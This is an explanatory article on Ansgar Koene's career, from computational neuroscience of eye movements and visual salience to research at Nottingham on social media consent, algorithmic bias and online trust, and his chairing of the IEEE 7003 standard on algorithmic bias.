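# Ansgar Koene's career, from computational neuroscience to AI ethics and regulation at EY

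## Training and research on eye movements, vision and robots

Ansgar Koene is a research scientist who became a specialist in the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence. He is Global AI Ethics and Regulatory Leader at the accounting and consulting firm EY and a part-time senior research fellow at the University of Nottingham, according to his undated EY staff profile, *Ansgar Koene*. Before either post he worked mainly in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical models and simulations, tested against experiments, to study how the brain works.

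Koene was a doctoral student at Utrecht University from 1998 to 2002 and a postdoctoral researcher in Lyon in 2003–2004 and in London in 2006, according to *Ansgar Koene, Ph.D*, his page on Neurotree, an online family tree of academic supervisors and students. By 2007 he was in Kyoto. An undated contributor profile on The Conversation also lists Taipei, Sheffield, Tokyo and Birmingham as places he worked before joining the Horizon Digital Economy Research institute at Nottingham, where he worked on social media data and algorithmic bias. He was the main author of a 2019 study for the European Parliament, and he chaired the working group behind a standard on bias that the engineering association IEEE published in January 2025.

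In that later work, an algorithmic system means the algorithms, the data and the way outputs are used, which together determine what happens to the people affected. A bank's lending system would include the scoring formula, the past repayment records and the rule that staff turn down anyone below a cut-off. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how such a system treats people or groups, and whether a difference is wrong depends on its justification and context. Few people object when a car insurer charges drivers more after a recent accident, but a surcharge for living in a particular neighbourhood is harder to defend.

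### Eye mechanics at Utrecht

Koene has a master's degree from Delft University of Technology and a doctorate from Utrecht, where Casper Erkelens supervised his thesis, *Eye mechanics and their implications for eye movement control*. The thesis deals with a problem that comes from the geometry of rotation. An eye can turn sideways, turn up or down, and twist about its line of sight, a movement called torsion. Pointing the gaze takes only the first two. Tweed (2007) explains in *Sensorimotor optimization in higher dimensions* that infinitely many eye orientations are therefore compatible with any one direction of gaze, so something has to determine which one the eye adopts.

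The order of the turns also matters. Suppose an eye looking straight ahead makes two 90-degree turns about axes fixed in the head, one to the left about the vertical axis and one downward about the left-right axis. If the leftward turn comes first, the gaze then lies along the left-right axis, so the second turn only twists the eye and the gaze stays left. If the downward turn comes first, the gaze then lies along the vertical axis, so the second turn only twists the eye and the gaze stays down. No real eye turns that far, but order also matters at ordinary angles. Two 20-degree turns made in opposite orders leave the eye in orientations about 7 degrees apart, mostly in twist.

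Addition takes no account of order, so a brain that simply added up its turning commands would lose track of where the eye was. Tweed and Vilis (1987) simulated controllers of roughly this kind and got large gaze errors that accumulated. Real eyes did better in an experiment Tweed describes, in which people sat in a rotating capsule and tried, in the dark, to keep looking at a target fixed in space. The capsule turned 10 degrees counter-clockwise and 60 degrees left, in one order or the other. The correct final eye positions for the two orders differ vertically by 10 degrees, and the five subjects' positions differed by 10.3 degrees on average.

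With the head still, the eye also keeps its torsion within a degree or two of zero, which is known as Listing's law. Researchers disagreed for years about how much of this the brain computes. Tweed thought that neural circuits do order-sensitive algebra. Other modellers, including Quaia and Optican, argued that simple commands could be enough if the mechanics of the eye handled the rest. Their argument depended on the pulleys, bands of soft tissue in the socket that guide the eye muscles. A pulley's position affects the direction in which its muscle pulls, and that direction changes as the eye turns.

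Koene approached the question by calculating what the mechanics would have to be. In *Mechanical interdependence of version and vergence eye movements*, Koene and Erkelens (2003) studied two kinds of movement that many models treat as separate: version, in which both eyes turn the same way, and vergence, in which they turn towards or away from each other to fixate something nearer or farther. They proved that the muscle activity needed for a vertical version movement depends on how far the eyes have already converged, wherever the pulleys are. Separate control of the two movements could still produce the torsion that the two-eyed extension of Listing's law describes, but only if the pulleys moved as the eyes converged. The mechanical explanation therefore remained possible, on a condition that anatomists could in principle check.

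In his thesis, Koene also challenged two simplifications that were common in models of the eye: that each opposing pair of muscles can be treated as a single muscle that both pushes and pulls, and that the three pairs act at right angles to one another. He fed the same muscle activations into models with and without these simplifications, compared where the simulated eyes ended up, and concluded that both simplifications give wrong predictions for the signals the brain must send. He and Erkelens returned to the first simplification in a 2004 paper on three-dimensional rotations, published in *Biological Cybernetics*. They showed how the relation between eye orientation and pulling direction can be used to test theories of eye control, and examined the consequences of assuming that the pulleys do not move.

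Another part of the thesis dealt with saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye from one point to another. Saccades away from the centre of the visual field have a different speed profile from saccades back towards it. Koene used a model of the eye to calculate, from recorded velocities, the muscle forces that must have produced them. He concluded that the difference probably comes from how a muscle's force changes with the speed at which it contracts.

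He continued to study saccades in Lyon, where he worked with Denis Pélisson at INSERM, the French medical research institute. Neurotree lists a model of the inaccurate saccades that follow damage to the cerebellum and a study of how adaptation carries over from one kind of saccade to another.

### Ambiguous images and items that stand out

Koene had already begun to work on perception at Utrecht. In bistable perception, a viewer sees an image alternate between two interpretations although the image itself does not change. In 2003 Koene published experiments with Hol and van Ee showing that viewers of a moving bistable display can deliberately influence what they see. Three years later he was sole author of a paper in *Neural Computation* that modelled voluntary control, random switching between percepts, and perceptual averaging, in which the viewer sees a compromise between conflicting cues.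 The paper drew on experiments reported in *Voluntary control and the dynamics of perceptual bi-stability* (van Ee, van Dam and Brouwer, 2005).

His best-documented experiment comes from University College London, where he worked with the computational neuroscientist Li Zhaoping (cited as Li on earlier papers and Zhaoping on later ones). A red dot among green dots catches the eye whether or not anyone is looking for it. Vision scientists call this pull on attention salience. Li's *A saliency map in primary visual cortex* (2002) proposed that the brain maps salience in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, rather than in higher areas, as the traditional view held. Neighbouring neurons in V1 suppress one another when they prefer similar features. If one bar differs from a field of otherwise identical bars, the neuron that responds to it escapes this suppression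 and responds most strongly. On this hypothesis, the strongest response at a location sets its salience, whether that neuron prefers a colour, a tilt or a direction of motion.

Koene and Zhaoping (2007) tested this in *Feature-specific interactions in salience from combined feature contrasts*, using targets that were odd in two ways at once. Zhaoping and Zhe (2015) describe the set-up in *Primary Visual Cortex as a Saliency Map*. Each display had 660 bars, all but one alike in colour, tilt and direction of motion. Eight observers pressed a button to report, as fast as they could, whether the odd bar was in the left or right half of the screen, and each gave about 300 reaction times for every type of target. The experimenters adjusted the displays to each observer so that targets with a single odd feature took around 0.6 seconds to find, and mixed the types at random so that observers could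 not know what to look for next.

A bar that is odd in both colour and tilt should be quicker to find even if the brain never combines the two features, because whichever signal is faster on a given trial wins. Suppose that each signal alone takes 0.5 seconds on half the trials and 0.7 on the other half, an average of 0.6. Both will be slow together on only a quarter of trials, so the faster of the two averages 0.55. This is the race model:

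$$RT_{CO} = \min(RT_C, RT_O)$$

where $RT$ is the reaction time, $C$ stands for colour and $O$ for orientation. The experiment therefore had to show whether people beat the race. They should beat it if V1 has neurons that respond to both features jointly, since such a neuron escapes suppression on both counts and adds a still stronger response.

Observers responded faster than the race model predicted when colour was combined with orientation and when motion was combined with orientation, but not when colour was combined with motion. This matches physiologists' earlier reports that V1 has neurons for the first two combinations and few or none for the third. It fits badly with the main rival, the feature summation hypothesis, which holds that the brain analyses each feature separately and then adds the results into one map, because adding should help with every pair. But the argument against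 summation depends heavily on the colour-motion result, which is a failure to find a difference in a sample of eight people.

Others have disputed this result. In *Visual search for singleton targets redundantly defined in two feature dimensions*, Krummenacher and Muller (2014) found that observers responded faster than a race between the two signals would predict for all three combinations. They found this again for colour and motion after matching the brightness of targets and background for each observer, more finely than Koene and Zhaoping had. They concluded that the brain combines the signals at some stage after V1. Zhaoping and Zhe replied that observers could have prepared for the target, because it was always red, moving or both, among still green items, and always near the centre of a small display. The objection is fair, since the V1 hypothesis concerns only attention that the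 observer has not directed, but it does not show that preparation produced the gain.

Zhaoping and Zhe also got a sharper test out of Koene's data. The original sessions had included bars that were odd in all three features, which the 2007 paper left out. If V1 has no neurons that respond jointly to colour, motion and orientation, then

$$\min(RT_{CMO}, RT_C, RT_M, RT_O) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(RT_{CM}, RT_{CO}, RT_{MO})$$

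should have the same distribution, because the same set of neural responses competes on each side. This predicts the whole spread of reaction times for the triple target from the other six types, with nothing to adjust. The data agreed. Six of the eight observers had completed the triple-target trials, and for an observer whose results the paper sets out in full, the same method clearly rejected the plain race model for colour and orientation, so it was capable of catching a wrong prediction. Areas beyond V1 do have neurons for all three features, which is why the authors take the agreement as evidence for V1 in particular, though they allow that those neurons might behave in a way that leaves the equation intact. This remains a second look at the same observers by the scientist who proposed the hypothesis, and physiologists' reports on whether V1 has colour-motion neurons still conflict.

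### A gaze reflex for a humanoid robot

In Kyoto, Koene worked at the research institute ATR and at NICT, Japan's communications research institute, on a humanoid robot called CB, for Computational Brain. The robot had 50 degrees of freedom, and other engineers had already described it in 2006. Koene contributed a design for how it should move its eyes and head when something sudden happens. He was first author, with Morén and other colleagues, of the 2007 workshop paper that sets out the design, *Gaze shift reflex in a humanoid active vision system*.

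The design copies the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that directs gaze. The system builds one map of salient places from cameras and another from two microphones, using the difference in a sound's arrival time at each. The sound map resolves direction to about 10 degrees, compared with 2 for vision, and does not distinguish front from back or high from low. The system converts both maps into coordinates centred on the current line of sight and adds them, together with any deliberate command to look somewhere. It then subtracts an inhibitory signal that acts as a threshold. When the threshold is high, only a flash, a bang or a sudden movement exceeds it.

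Most models of the time then picked the strongest location and ignored the others. Koene and colleagues had the robot aim for the centre of gravity of everything above the threshold, which avoids a slow round of competition but can misdirect the gaze when two strong events coincide. Equally strong signals 10 degrees to the left and 30 degrees to the right would send the gaze 10 degrees to the right, where there may be nothing to see. Koene and colleagues accepted this because such coincidences are rare and because monkeys make the same mistake. They reported no trials on the robot, and described the model as still in development and intended to become part of CB's control system.

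The robot created its visual map using the method of Itti, Koch and Niebur, which analyses features separately and then merges them. In the same year, Koene and Zhaoping argued against this family of models as an account of human vision. The inconsistency matters slightly because the team built the system to understand primates better, but the map was only an input to the part they were modelling closely.

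In *koene*, an undated profile on CoMSES Net, a website where researchers share computational models, Koene describes the philosophy behind such work as "understanding through creating". He believes robots and programs modelled on living things can help engineers build more flexible tools and help scientists understand how animals deal with their surroundings. He says his core interest is how humans and other creatures perceive and act, and how the interplay between the two shapes them. He considers this question too broad for any one discipline.

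When he wrote that profile, his most recent post was at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute in Tokyo. The Conversation lists National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei and the University of Sheffield between Kyoto and RIKEN, and the University of Birmingham after RIKEN, but gives no dates for any of the four. Neurotree still lists him under psychology at Birmingham, his last post before Nottingham.

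## Research at Nottingham on social media data, bias and trust

At Nottingham, Koene joined Horizon, where researchers from many disciplines study how digital technology might change the way people live and work. By 2015 he was a senior research fellow there. He then worked on three publicly funded projects, which dealt in turn with consent to the use of social media data, algorithmic bias, and trust in online platforms.

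### CaSMa and consent to research

The first project was Citizen-centric approaches to Social Media Analysis, or CaSMa. The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) provided more than £400,000 for two years of work, according to the University of Nottingham's *Protecting our rights to privacy and digital dignity* (2015). Derek McAuley of Horizon was principal investigator, and the main outside partner was iRights, a coalition for young people's rights online. According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *CaSMa*, the team counted email, chat and phone location data as social media, along with Twitter and Facebook, and wanted any analysis of such data to require the explicit consent of the person concerned.

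In 2014 researchers criticised Facebook for an experiment that changed what almost 700,000 people saw in their news feeds, to find out whether this affected their emotions. Facebook's terms included a clause about using data for research, but Elvira Perez Vallejos, a health communication researcher on the CaSMa team, said that this was not informed consent. She also said that the experiment was potentially dangerous because the users might include children or people with mental health problems.

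Even posts that anyone can read may raise this problem. Koene (2015), in *Social Media Research*, asked whether a post is public because of the platform's policy or because of how people use the platform. Suppose a woman with 40 followers complains on Twitter about her stay in hospital. Her account is open to everyone, but she is talking to friends. A researcher who quotes her in a journal gives her words an audience she did not choose, and a search for the quotation may lead back to her. Williams, Burnap and Sloan reached a similar view, partly from a survey of Twitter users. They argued that Twitter's terms may allow researchers to quote posts without consent, but that social scientists should hold themselves to a stricter standard.

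Koene acknowledged that asking for consent can also bias the sample, because people with socially accepted views may be more willing to share their data. Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts about a vaccine are favourable and 200 are hostile. If half of the favourable authors consent but only a fifth of the hostile ones do, the researcher is left with 400 favourable posts and 40 hostile ones, and the hostile share falls from 20% to 9%. Koene also left open whether researchers should ask when they collect the data, when they analyse it or just before they publish.

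CaSMa's researchers also wanted people to have a realistic way to withdraw consent. If a team copies 10,000 tweets, sends the file to a partner university and publishes a table of word counts, someone who then deletes her tweet from Twitter does not remove it from either copy. To withdraw, she has to know that the study exists and whom to contact. The researchers have to be able to find her posts, so they must keep some link between the data and her account, although destroying such links is a common way to protect privacy. They also need to know who holds copies. Since nobody can recall a table that people have already read, they should tell her at the start when it will be too late to withdraw.

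Koene complained that academics debated these questions by guessing what citizens wanted. In his 2015 survey, "Conditions for Consent to analyze Social Media data", he asked the public what they would want to know before taking part in social media research, which kinds of research they would actively agree to, and how much they expected to be told about who was doing the work, how, and why. *CaSMa*, the record kept by UKRI, the UK's national research funding body, lists the survey as still running and gives no results. Any results would have needed careful interpretation, because people who volunteer for a survey about privacy probably care about it more than most. Carter, Koene and colleagues put similar questions to academics in *Understanding Academic Attitudes Towards the Ethical Challenges Posed by Social Media Research*.

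In January 2016 Koene submitted evidence to a House of Commons committee on the Investigatory Powers Bill, the government's proposed law on surveillance of communications. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Ansgar Koene* (Koene, 2016) presented CaSMa's principles of explicit consent and workable withdrawal. Both are hard to apply to surveillance, since a state does not normally ask permission of the people it watches. The team also discussed the bill with Home Office staff. UKRI classes this work as a contribution to a national consultation, which does not show that it changed the law.

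### UnBias and its youth juries

The next project, UnBias, studied what platforms do with the data they have, including how people experience systems that filter and recommend, such as news feeds and search engines, and how designers build them. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded it from September 2016 to December 2018, according to UnBias' *About us*. Nottingham led the work, with Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. They had applied for more than £1 million (the £13.3 million in UKRI's record looks like a mistake). Koene was first author of the project's paper on editorial responsibility and of a 2018 overview, *UnBias*, written with Dowthwaite and colleagues. He also co-authored the project's work with young people. UnBias included his work on P7003, the IEEE project on algorithmic bias, and contact with the European Parliament's technology assessment panel.

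Much of its evidence came from two-hour workshops called youth juries. In the version that UnBias published for other groups to use, participants start by mapping their online lives, sticking the logos of apps and websites on a roll of paper. The facilitator then brings out a black box, which represents an algorithm, and cards naming the data that a company might feed into it. Participants discuss what each kind of data is worth to them and to the company. Then each participant fills in a sheet about their "filter bubble", writing down what a personalised service probably shows them and what it probably leaves out.

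After a break the group considers a case of plagiarism or inappropriate content. Participants list everyone who might be to blame, argue about each and vote. The last half hour is about transparency. The facilitator brings back the black box, asks what people would like to know about it, and reveals its sides one at a time. For each side, participants discuss whether its information would help them understand the algorithm or trust the company behind it. They finish with recommendations.

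The first juries mostly discussed scenarios. Dowthwaite, Creswick and colleagues (2018) report in *UnBias Youth Juries* that feedback from these sessions led the team to try interactive tasks, hoping to prompt more debate.

The UnBias team ran 14 youth juries in February and March 2017 and 13 more between November 2017 and April 2018, according to *Youth Juries*, the project's report for participants. Over 250 people took part, mostly aged 13 to 17.

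These figures exclude an earlier set of juries on digital rights, which Perez Vallejos led under CaSMa with iRights, later renamed 5Rights. Perez Vallejos (2017), in *Announcement*, counts nine of these juries, held in Leeds, London and Nottingham with 108 people aged 12 to 17. UKRI's record lists 18 juries, and it is unclear why the counts differ.

The UnBias participants were fairly relaxed about companies knowing their shoe size or taste in music, but not their home address, school, health or location. Many liked having algorithms find things for them. They also worried about mistakes, about seeing only opinions they agreed with, and about the motives and power of the people who program the algorithms. Many felt powerless because they had to accept long, confusing terms to use a site and could not fully delete what they had posted. They wanted shorter terms, school lessons about algorithms,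 and controls to adjust an algorithm or turn it off. Many also wanted regulation, though one participant doubted it could work when people disagree about what is ethical.

Most participants saw little use in companies publishing their code. One said that "realistically 95% of people aren't going to even know what it means". The researchers had expected this. UnBias' *Our Mission* warns that most users would find code even harder to follow than terms and conditions. Some participants suggested videos or bullet points instead.

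All of this is better evidence of what young people think after discussing algorithms than of what they think beforehand. Participants are likely to mention filter bubbles when a facilitator has given them sheets on the subject. Almost 96% of participants said they had learnt at least something about how the internet affects their lives, so they were no longer typical of people their age who had not attended.

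That matters less for producing teaching material, which was one of the project's main aims. Its "fairness toolkit" includes Awareness Cards for group discussion and worksheets called TrustScapes. The team demonstrated the toolkit in 2018 at a workshop with the UK branch of the Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet. The project's original plans were more technical. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *UnBias* describes hackathons in which programmers and young people would produce fairer algorithms together, as a step towards a platform that would give users more control over what they see.

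### The argument about Facebook

UnBias started during two public rows about Facebook. The company had removed the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl, classing it as nudity. It had also dismissed the human editors of its "trending" news section after accusations of political bias, and the software that replaced them then promoted inaccurate and sexually explicit stories. UnBias' *News algorithms bias and editorial responsibility* (2016) presents an article by Koene in The Conversation as his view of these events. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, insisted that it was a technology company, not a media company. The distinction matters legally because media regulation and libel law apply to publishers.

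Koene (2016), in *Facebook's algorithms give it more editorial responsibility*, argued that automation did not relieve the company of editorial responsibility. How prominently a site displays a post strongly affects how far it spreads, so a ranking algorithm can have much the same effect as an editor choosing the front page. The algorithm is not neutral, because it ranks posts according to a set of values, and a designer has chosen either those values or the data they come from. Ranking by clicks, for instance, favours tempting posts over informative ones. Koene concluded that the people who set the values, usually the company's bosses, remain responsible. He wanted platforms to publish their selection criteria and to be regulated.

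This is a good argument that automation does not reduce responsibility. Koene's title makes the stronger claim that automation increases responsibility, which needs another premise, perhaps that one change to a ranking system can affect every user at once.

*Editorial responsibilities arising from personalization algorithms*, a 2017 paper by Koene, Vallejos and colleagues, developed the case that platforms have such responsibilities. The paper cites Zeynep Tufekci's observations of the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, against platforms' frequent claim that they only rearrange what others have written. Early reports spread very quickly on Twitter, which did not filter its feed, but hardly appeared on Facebook, even for people who had shown interest in them on Twitter. Facebook's feed was full of the "ice bucket challenge". The contrast suggests that filtering made the difference, but nobody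 ran an experiment, and people may have posted different things on the two sites.

Koene and his co-authors also disputed the platforms' further claim that their algorithms just follow each user's preferences. They argued that users cannot see how the system defines relevance and have no real means of steering it, whereas the company can adjust it at will, as Facebook did in its experiment on emotions. They left aside the removal of content that breaks a platform's rules, so this fuller version of the argument does not cover the Vietnam photograph.

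Natali Helberger, a legal scholar, raised a more serious objection on an LSE blog in September 2016. She accepted that social networks are editors of a kind, but argued that the rules for traditional editors don't suit them. She pointed out that the variety of news people see on a social network depends on both its technical design and what users do. Every reader of a newspaper gets a page that an editor has approved, but nobody at Facebook has approved the particular page that one user sees. Helberger wanted research into how design choices affect diversity, and expected any new duties to be organisational and technical. For example, a platform might have to check whether a change to its ranking narrows the range of news sources people see.

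The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, in *Media in the Age of Algorithms*, accepted that Facebook had become a gatekeeper but argued that Google had long ranked content without judging it as an editor would. Koene's point about values is a reasonable answer to O'Reilly, since any ranking signal favours some content over other content, but it does not answer Helberger, who also holds designers responsible. By 2017 her position and Koene's were fairly close. He and his co-authors wrote of "editorial-like responsibility" and asked platforms to consult the people their algorithms affect, which is closer to a duty on designers than to press law.

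### ReEnTrust and user trust

ReEnTrust, the successor to UnBias, was a project on how platforms might regain users' trust. It ran from December 2018 to May 2021. Marina Jirotka at Oxford led it, with Edinburgh and Nottingham as partners. EPSRC awarded it almost £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Online tool to help establish trust in AI*. Koene was a co-investigator at Horizon and a named contact for the policy brief. He is not an author of the project's papers on its trust questionnaire or on explanations.

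In *Developing a Measure of Online Wellbeing and User Trust*, Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues describe nine three-hour workshops that the Nottingham team ran between April and July 2019 with 34 people aged 16 to 25 and 40 people over 65. Participants tried booking a hotel on two websites, discussed scenarios about trust, worked in groups on ideas for an online tool, and filled in questionnaires before and after. About 78% had abandoned a website or service because they did not trust it. When they rated what affected their trust, a site's reputation came first and its use of personal data second. In their written answers, they most often mentioned security, such as the padlock symbol in a browser.

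For *Understanding User Perceptions of Trustworthiness in E-recruitment Systems*, Ogunniye, Legastelois and colleagues built a mock recruitment site to study how explanations affect trust. In August 2020, 110 people used it to see how three algorithms ranked fictional applicants for a job. The site explained in words, for example, that one algorithm gave most weight to experience and then to qualifications. Afterwards, 81.8% agreed that the explanations increased their trust in the algorithms, and 22.7% agreed that the explanations decreased it. The percentages total more than 100, so at least five people agreed with both statements.

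Participants also rated the site as fairer and more trustworthy than recruitment sites in general. On a five-point scale, average trustworthiness rose from 3.81 to 4.13. The rating for transparency, which the explanations should have improved most directly, rose only from 3.82 to 3.98, and the researchers did not count this as significant. They print the same test statistic for both changes, so at least one is a misprint. The comparison is also weak because participants were comparing their general impression of real sites, where a job might be at stake, with a research demonstration they had just used. No group used the same site without explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the site.

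More trust is not always better, either. An explanation should lower people's trust if it reveals that an algorithm ranks them by a foolish rule. The 13- to 17-year-olds in a later ReEnTrust study, summarised in Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEntrust project*, regarded transparency as only a first step. They also wanted more regulation and more control over how platforms use their information.

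According to Horizon Digital Economy Research's *ReEnTrust*, the project had promised a "trust index" that would let users easily judge how far they could trust a platform. The Trust Index that Dowthwaite and colleagues later developed is instead a questionnaire about the user, covering how much trust matters to them online, how trusting they are, and what affects their trust in different situations. It may be useful to researchers, but no one can use it to judge whether a particular platform deserves trust.

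Answers to the questions in a good scale tend to correlate. Researchers measure this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, usually looking for 0.7 or more. The trust statements from the workshops reached only 0.249, so the team wrote new ones. Dowthwaite, Perez Vallejos and colleagues later tested these on 260 people in *An Exploration of how Trust Online Relates to Psychological and Subjective Wellbeing*. The questions on how trusting people are reached 0.87, and those on the importance of trust reached 0.67. The median score for importance was 4.2 out of 5, against 3.5 for actual trust. Although the project was about trust in algorithms, participants were neutral on whether a site's algorithms affected their trust in it.

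Small groups like these are a poor measure of how common an opinion is. Even with a random sample of 34 young adults, a result of 50% could be off by about 17 percentage points either way. The workshop team recruited through social media, fliers and groups such as the University of the Third Age, a network of learning groups for older people, and accepted only regular internet users, so the participants were not a random sample. In the recruitment study, 88% of participants had a degree. None of these studies would include people who distrust the internet enough to stay off it, although their reasons would be especially relevant. The workshops can still turn up reasons for distrust that researchers had not thought of, and show which questions people misunderstand. Older participants, for instance, often skipped or misread statements about interacting with others online.

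ReEnTrust's *Rebuilding and enhancing trust in algorithms*, the policy brief that lists Koene as a contact, recommends involving users in decisions and matching explanations to their audience. It also calls for a regulator or accredited third party to certify any algorithm with a significant impact on people. The workshop questionnaires and the recruitment study did not test whether a certificate would make people trust an algorithm, or examine what an assessor would have to check.

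## Chairing the IEEE standard on algorithmic bias

From 2017 Koene chaired a working group at the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the part of the engineering association that publishes technical standards. The group set out to write a standard on algorithmic bias, which would give assessors who certify algorithms a written account of good practice to compare them with. In an IEEE standard, volunteers from companies, universities and elsewhere agree on how to do something, such as how wireless devices exchange data. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The project was numbered P7003, with the P marking unfinished work, and it produced the standard IEEE 7003-2024.

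Koene (2017), in *Algorithmic bias*, credits the proposal to himself and Paula Boddington of the University of Oxford, with support from John Havens, executive director of IEEE's initiative on the ethics of AI. IEEE SA (2017) approved the project that February. UnBias' *IEEE Standard for Algorithm Bias Considerations (P7003)* invited anyone interested to the first meeting, on 5 May, and the group then met online about once a month. The UnBias grant covered Koene's work on the standard and that of the group's secretary, Liz Dowthwaite. P7003 dealt with how a system's results affect people, and a sister project, P7001, with making the system's workings transparent to users and regulators.

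Koene argued for the standard on the grounds that people rarely put bias into an algorithm on purpose. He mentioned passport-photo software that registered Asian people's eyes as closed, and Google's advertising system, which appeared to show better-paid jobs more often to men. Following a White House report, he attributed such results mainly to outdated or incomplete data, to past discrimination preserved in the data, and to systems that treat a correlation as a cause. Developers don't know about bias that nobody intended, so they will find it only by looking. The claim that bias is rarely deliberate is a little weak, because intent is hard to prove when companies keep their systems secret, and the known cases may therefore not be typical. But the argument for looking still holds, since someone would have to look for deliberate bias too.

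### Unjustified and inappropriate bias

The group then had to decide which differences in treatment developers should look for. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) defines bias as unjustified if a system treats people differently based on criteria with no stated operational justification, and as inappropriate if the bias is legally or morally unacceptable in the society where the system operates. Its main example is results that differ strongly by race, gender or sexuality.

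A system can have either fault without the other. Suppose a shop's website offers free delivery only to customers whose account numbers end in 7, because a programmer forgot to switch off a test. No one could justify this, but few people would call it immoral. A car insurer that charges young men more than young women because they have more accidents has an operational reason, but the surcharge is still inappropriate in a country that forbids pricing by sex. The shop can find its mistake by reading its code, but the insurer has to know the law and public opinion in every country where it sells policies, and may need different prices in each.

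Under the definition of "unjustified", any stated reason, even a bad one, is enough to justify a criterion. A company could write "increases revenue" beside almost any criterion. Koene and his co-authors partly dealt with this by expecting developers to explain why each criterion is relevant to the task and why it is legally and socially appropriate.

### The working group in 2018

By early 2018 the group had 78 participants, drawn about equally from universities, industry and civil society. They took part as individuals, not as delegates of their employers, and only the chair and vice-chair had to belong to IEEE. Many did not state their expertise. Among those who did, 18 named computer science, 8 engineering, 6 law and 3 social science.

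Half of the participants gave their location, and 26 of those 39 were in North America or western Europe. Koene and colleagues acknowledged this as a strong bias that they had not yet resolved. It mattered to the group's work because what counts as inappropriate varies between societies. The group had only one known member in Africa, in Uganda, so it was poorly placed to judge what people across that continent would accept.

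For eight months the members mostly discussed what the standard might contain. In January 2018 they began to take on individual sections, preferably in teams of at least two. They also collected cases for an annex, including Tay, a chatbot that users had corrupted by feeding it biased messages, and a beauty contest judged by an algorithm that seemed to favour lighter skin. A member who had worked with industry on standards suggested the annex to persuade companies that ethics standards were worth using.

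Once the group had approved a draft, IEEE SA would invite members interested in the subject to vote. If at least 75% approved, a review committee would check the draft against IEEE's rules and the Standards Board would decide by simple majority. This procedure is a good test of whether specialists agree, but it does not require evidence that companies that follow the standard end up with fairer systems.

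### Delay and a change of chair

Koene and colleagues expected IEEE to publish the standard two and a half to three years after the original proposal, which would have been around the end of 2019. IEEE published it on 24 January 2025, almost eight years after approving the project.

The group's dependence on volunteers probably explains much of the delay. When it planned a face-to-face meeting for early 2019, it had no money for travel, according to IEEE's *P7003 Draft Minutes* (2018). Ernst & Young, later Koene's employer, offered linked rooms in London and New York. By 2022 attendance was a problem. The June meeting lacked a quorum (IEEE, 2022), as did the August meeting (IEEE, 2022), so the members present could not approve even the minutes of earlier meetings. The thirteen people who attended in October were still discussing whether to include any example cases, and in November the group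 needed someone to take over and rewrite the section on human factors.

On 21 September 2023, the IEEE SA board approved a revised description of the existing P7003 project, on condition that the responsible committee add its reply to reviewers' comments (IEEE SA, 2023). The board also extended the project to the end of 2024. The working group's members had rewritten their scope in late 2022, and IEEE's rules allow a group to cover less than its authorised scope but not more. The official catalogue entry, *IEEE Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (2025), gives 21 September 2023 as the date of project approval, which wrongly suggests that the work took 16 months.

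The group finished with three weeks to spare. The review committee recommended Draft 1.5 on 10 December 2024, according to IEEE SA (2025), and the board approved it the next day. IEEE SA (2025) also lists a further extension for P7003 to the end of 2025 among that day's business, presumably in case the draft failed.

By then Koene was probably no longer in charge. At a meeting in October 2022, the plan was for section leads to send him their latest text for the chair's new master document (IEEE, 2022). Gerlinde Weger, a consultant on AI ethics and organisational change, attended that meeting as an ordinary voting member. The catalogue entry for the published standard names Weger as chair. She attended the review committee's meeting in December 2024 as a guest, and Koene is not on the attendance list. The handover therefore happened after October 2022 and most likely before December 2024.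 Horizon Digital Economy Research's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* names only Koene as chair, which is fair to his years of work but omits Weger, who was chair at the end.

### How an organisation applies the standard

IEEE offers the standard as a free PDF through its GET Program. The standard covers a system's whole life, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes its approach as iterative, meaning that an organisation returns to earlier steps as it learns more. In 2018 Koene and colleagues explained the idea using the example of an online retailer developing a product recommendation system. Their example has no figures, so all the figures that follow are invented.

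The retailer starts with requirements: what the system is for, where it will operate, and which criteria it will use to rank products. Even the choice of goal can introduce bias. The Fast Mode's *Using Bias Intentionally in Artificial Intelligence*, an article promoting the working group's approach, gives the example of software that manages workers for maximum output and ignores their health. Similarly, a recommender that aims only at total sales can overlook a small group of customers because they barely affect the total.

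The retailer also opens a bias profile, the running record of its decisions, risks and tests. If the team decides to test the system separately for blind customers, an entry might record who made that decision, why, and what the tests found. Two years later, a new manager or a regulator could see what the company had known and when.

The next step is to identify stakeholders, meaning the people who use the system and those it affects. For the retailer, these include customers with visual impairments, some of whom use screen readers, programs that read a web page aloud. Koene and colleagues had used visual impairment as their example in 2018. Yet in October 2022 members noticed that their draft still did not cover disability rights, and one of them, Clare James, agreed to send material. This oversight is good evidence for the argument that people have to look for such gaps deliberately.

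Data representation is about whether the data include enough people from each group. Suppose 2% of the retailer's customers use screen readers. A random test sample of 500 customers will contain about ten of them. If the system serves six of the ten well, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 80%. The retailer can learn little from this sample about how well the system serves screen-reader users, even though the sample closely matches the customer base. It would do better to recruit a few hundred screen-reader users for the test.

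In the risk and impact assessment, the retailer considers what would happen if the system worked badly for one of these groups. A poor recommendation for a novel wastes a few minutes, but if the same system determines who sees a discount on groceries, its errors cost people money every week. In that case, the retailer should set a higher standard before launch.

Evaluation shows how large the problem is. Suppose the larger test finds that the system serves screen-reader users well 60% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The overall rate is

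$$0.02 \times 60\% + 0.98 \times 90\% = 89.4\%$$

This looks like a success but hides a gap of 30 percentage points. Bringing screen-reader users up to 90% would raise the overall rate by only 0.6 points, while a one-point improvement for everyone else would raise it by 0.98, so a team with a target for the overall rate would sensibly work on the majority. The retailer has to measure and report the groups separately.

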